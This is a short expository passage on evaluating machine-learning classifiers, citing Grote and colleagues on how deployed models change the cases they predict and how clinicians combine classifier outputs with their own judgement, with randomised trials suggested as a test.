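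Using a classifier can also change the cases it has to classify. Grote and colleagues give the example of epidemiological models that inform decisions about lockdowns, which then affect the epidemic the models were predicting. People who learn that a fraud detector flags one kind of purchase will switch to another. A test set collected beforehand can't contain these changes, though a developer may be able to predict some of them.

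In a clinic, a doctor usually combines the classifier's output with her own judgement. Diagnoses could therefore get worse with an accurate classifier if she trusts it in the wrong cases, or improve with a mediocre one if she catches its mistakes. Grote and colleagues report an argument by Genin and Grote (2021) that ordinary evaluations can't show whether clinicians decide more reliably with a classifier than without one. Ideally, hospitals would test this with randomised trials, as they do for drugs, although trials of software raise methodological problems of their own.
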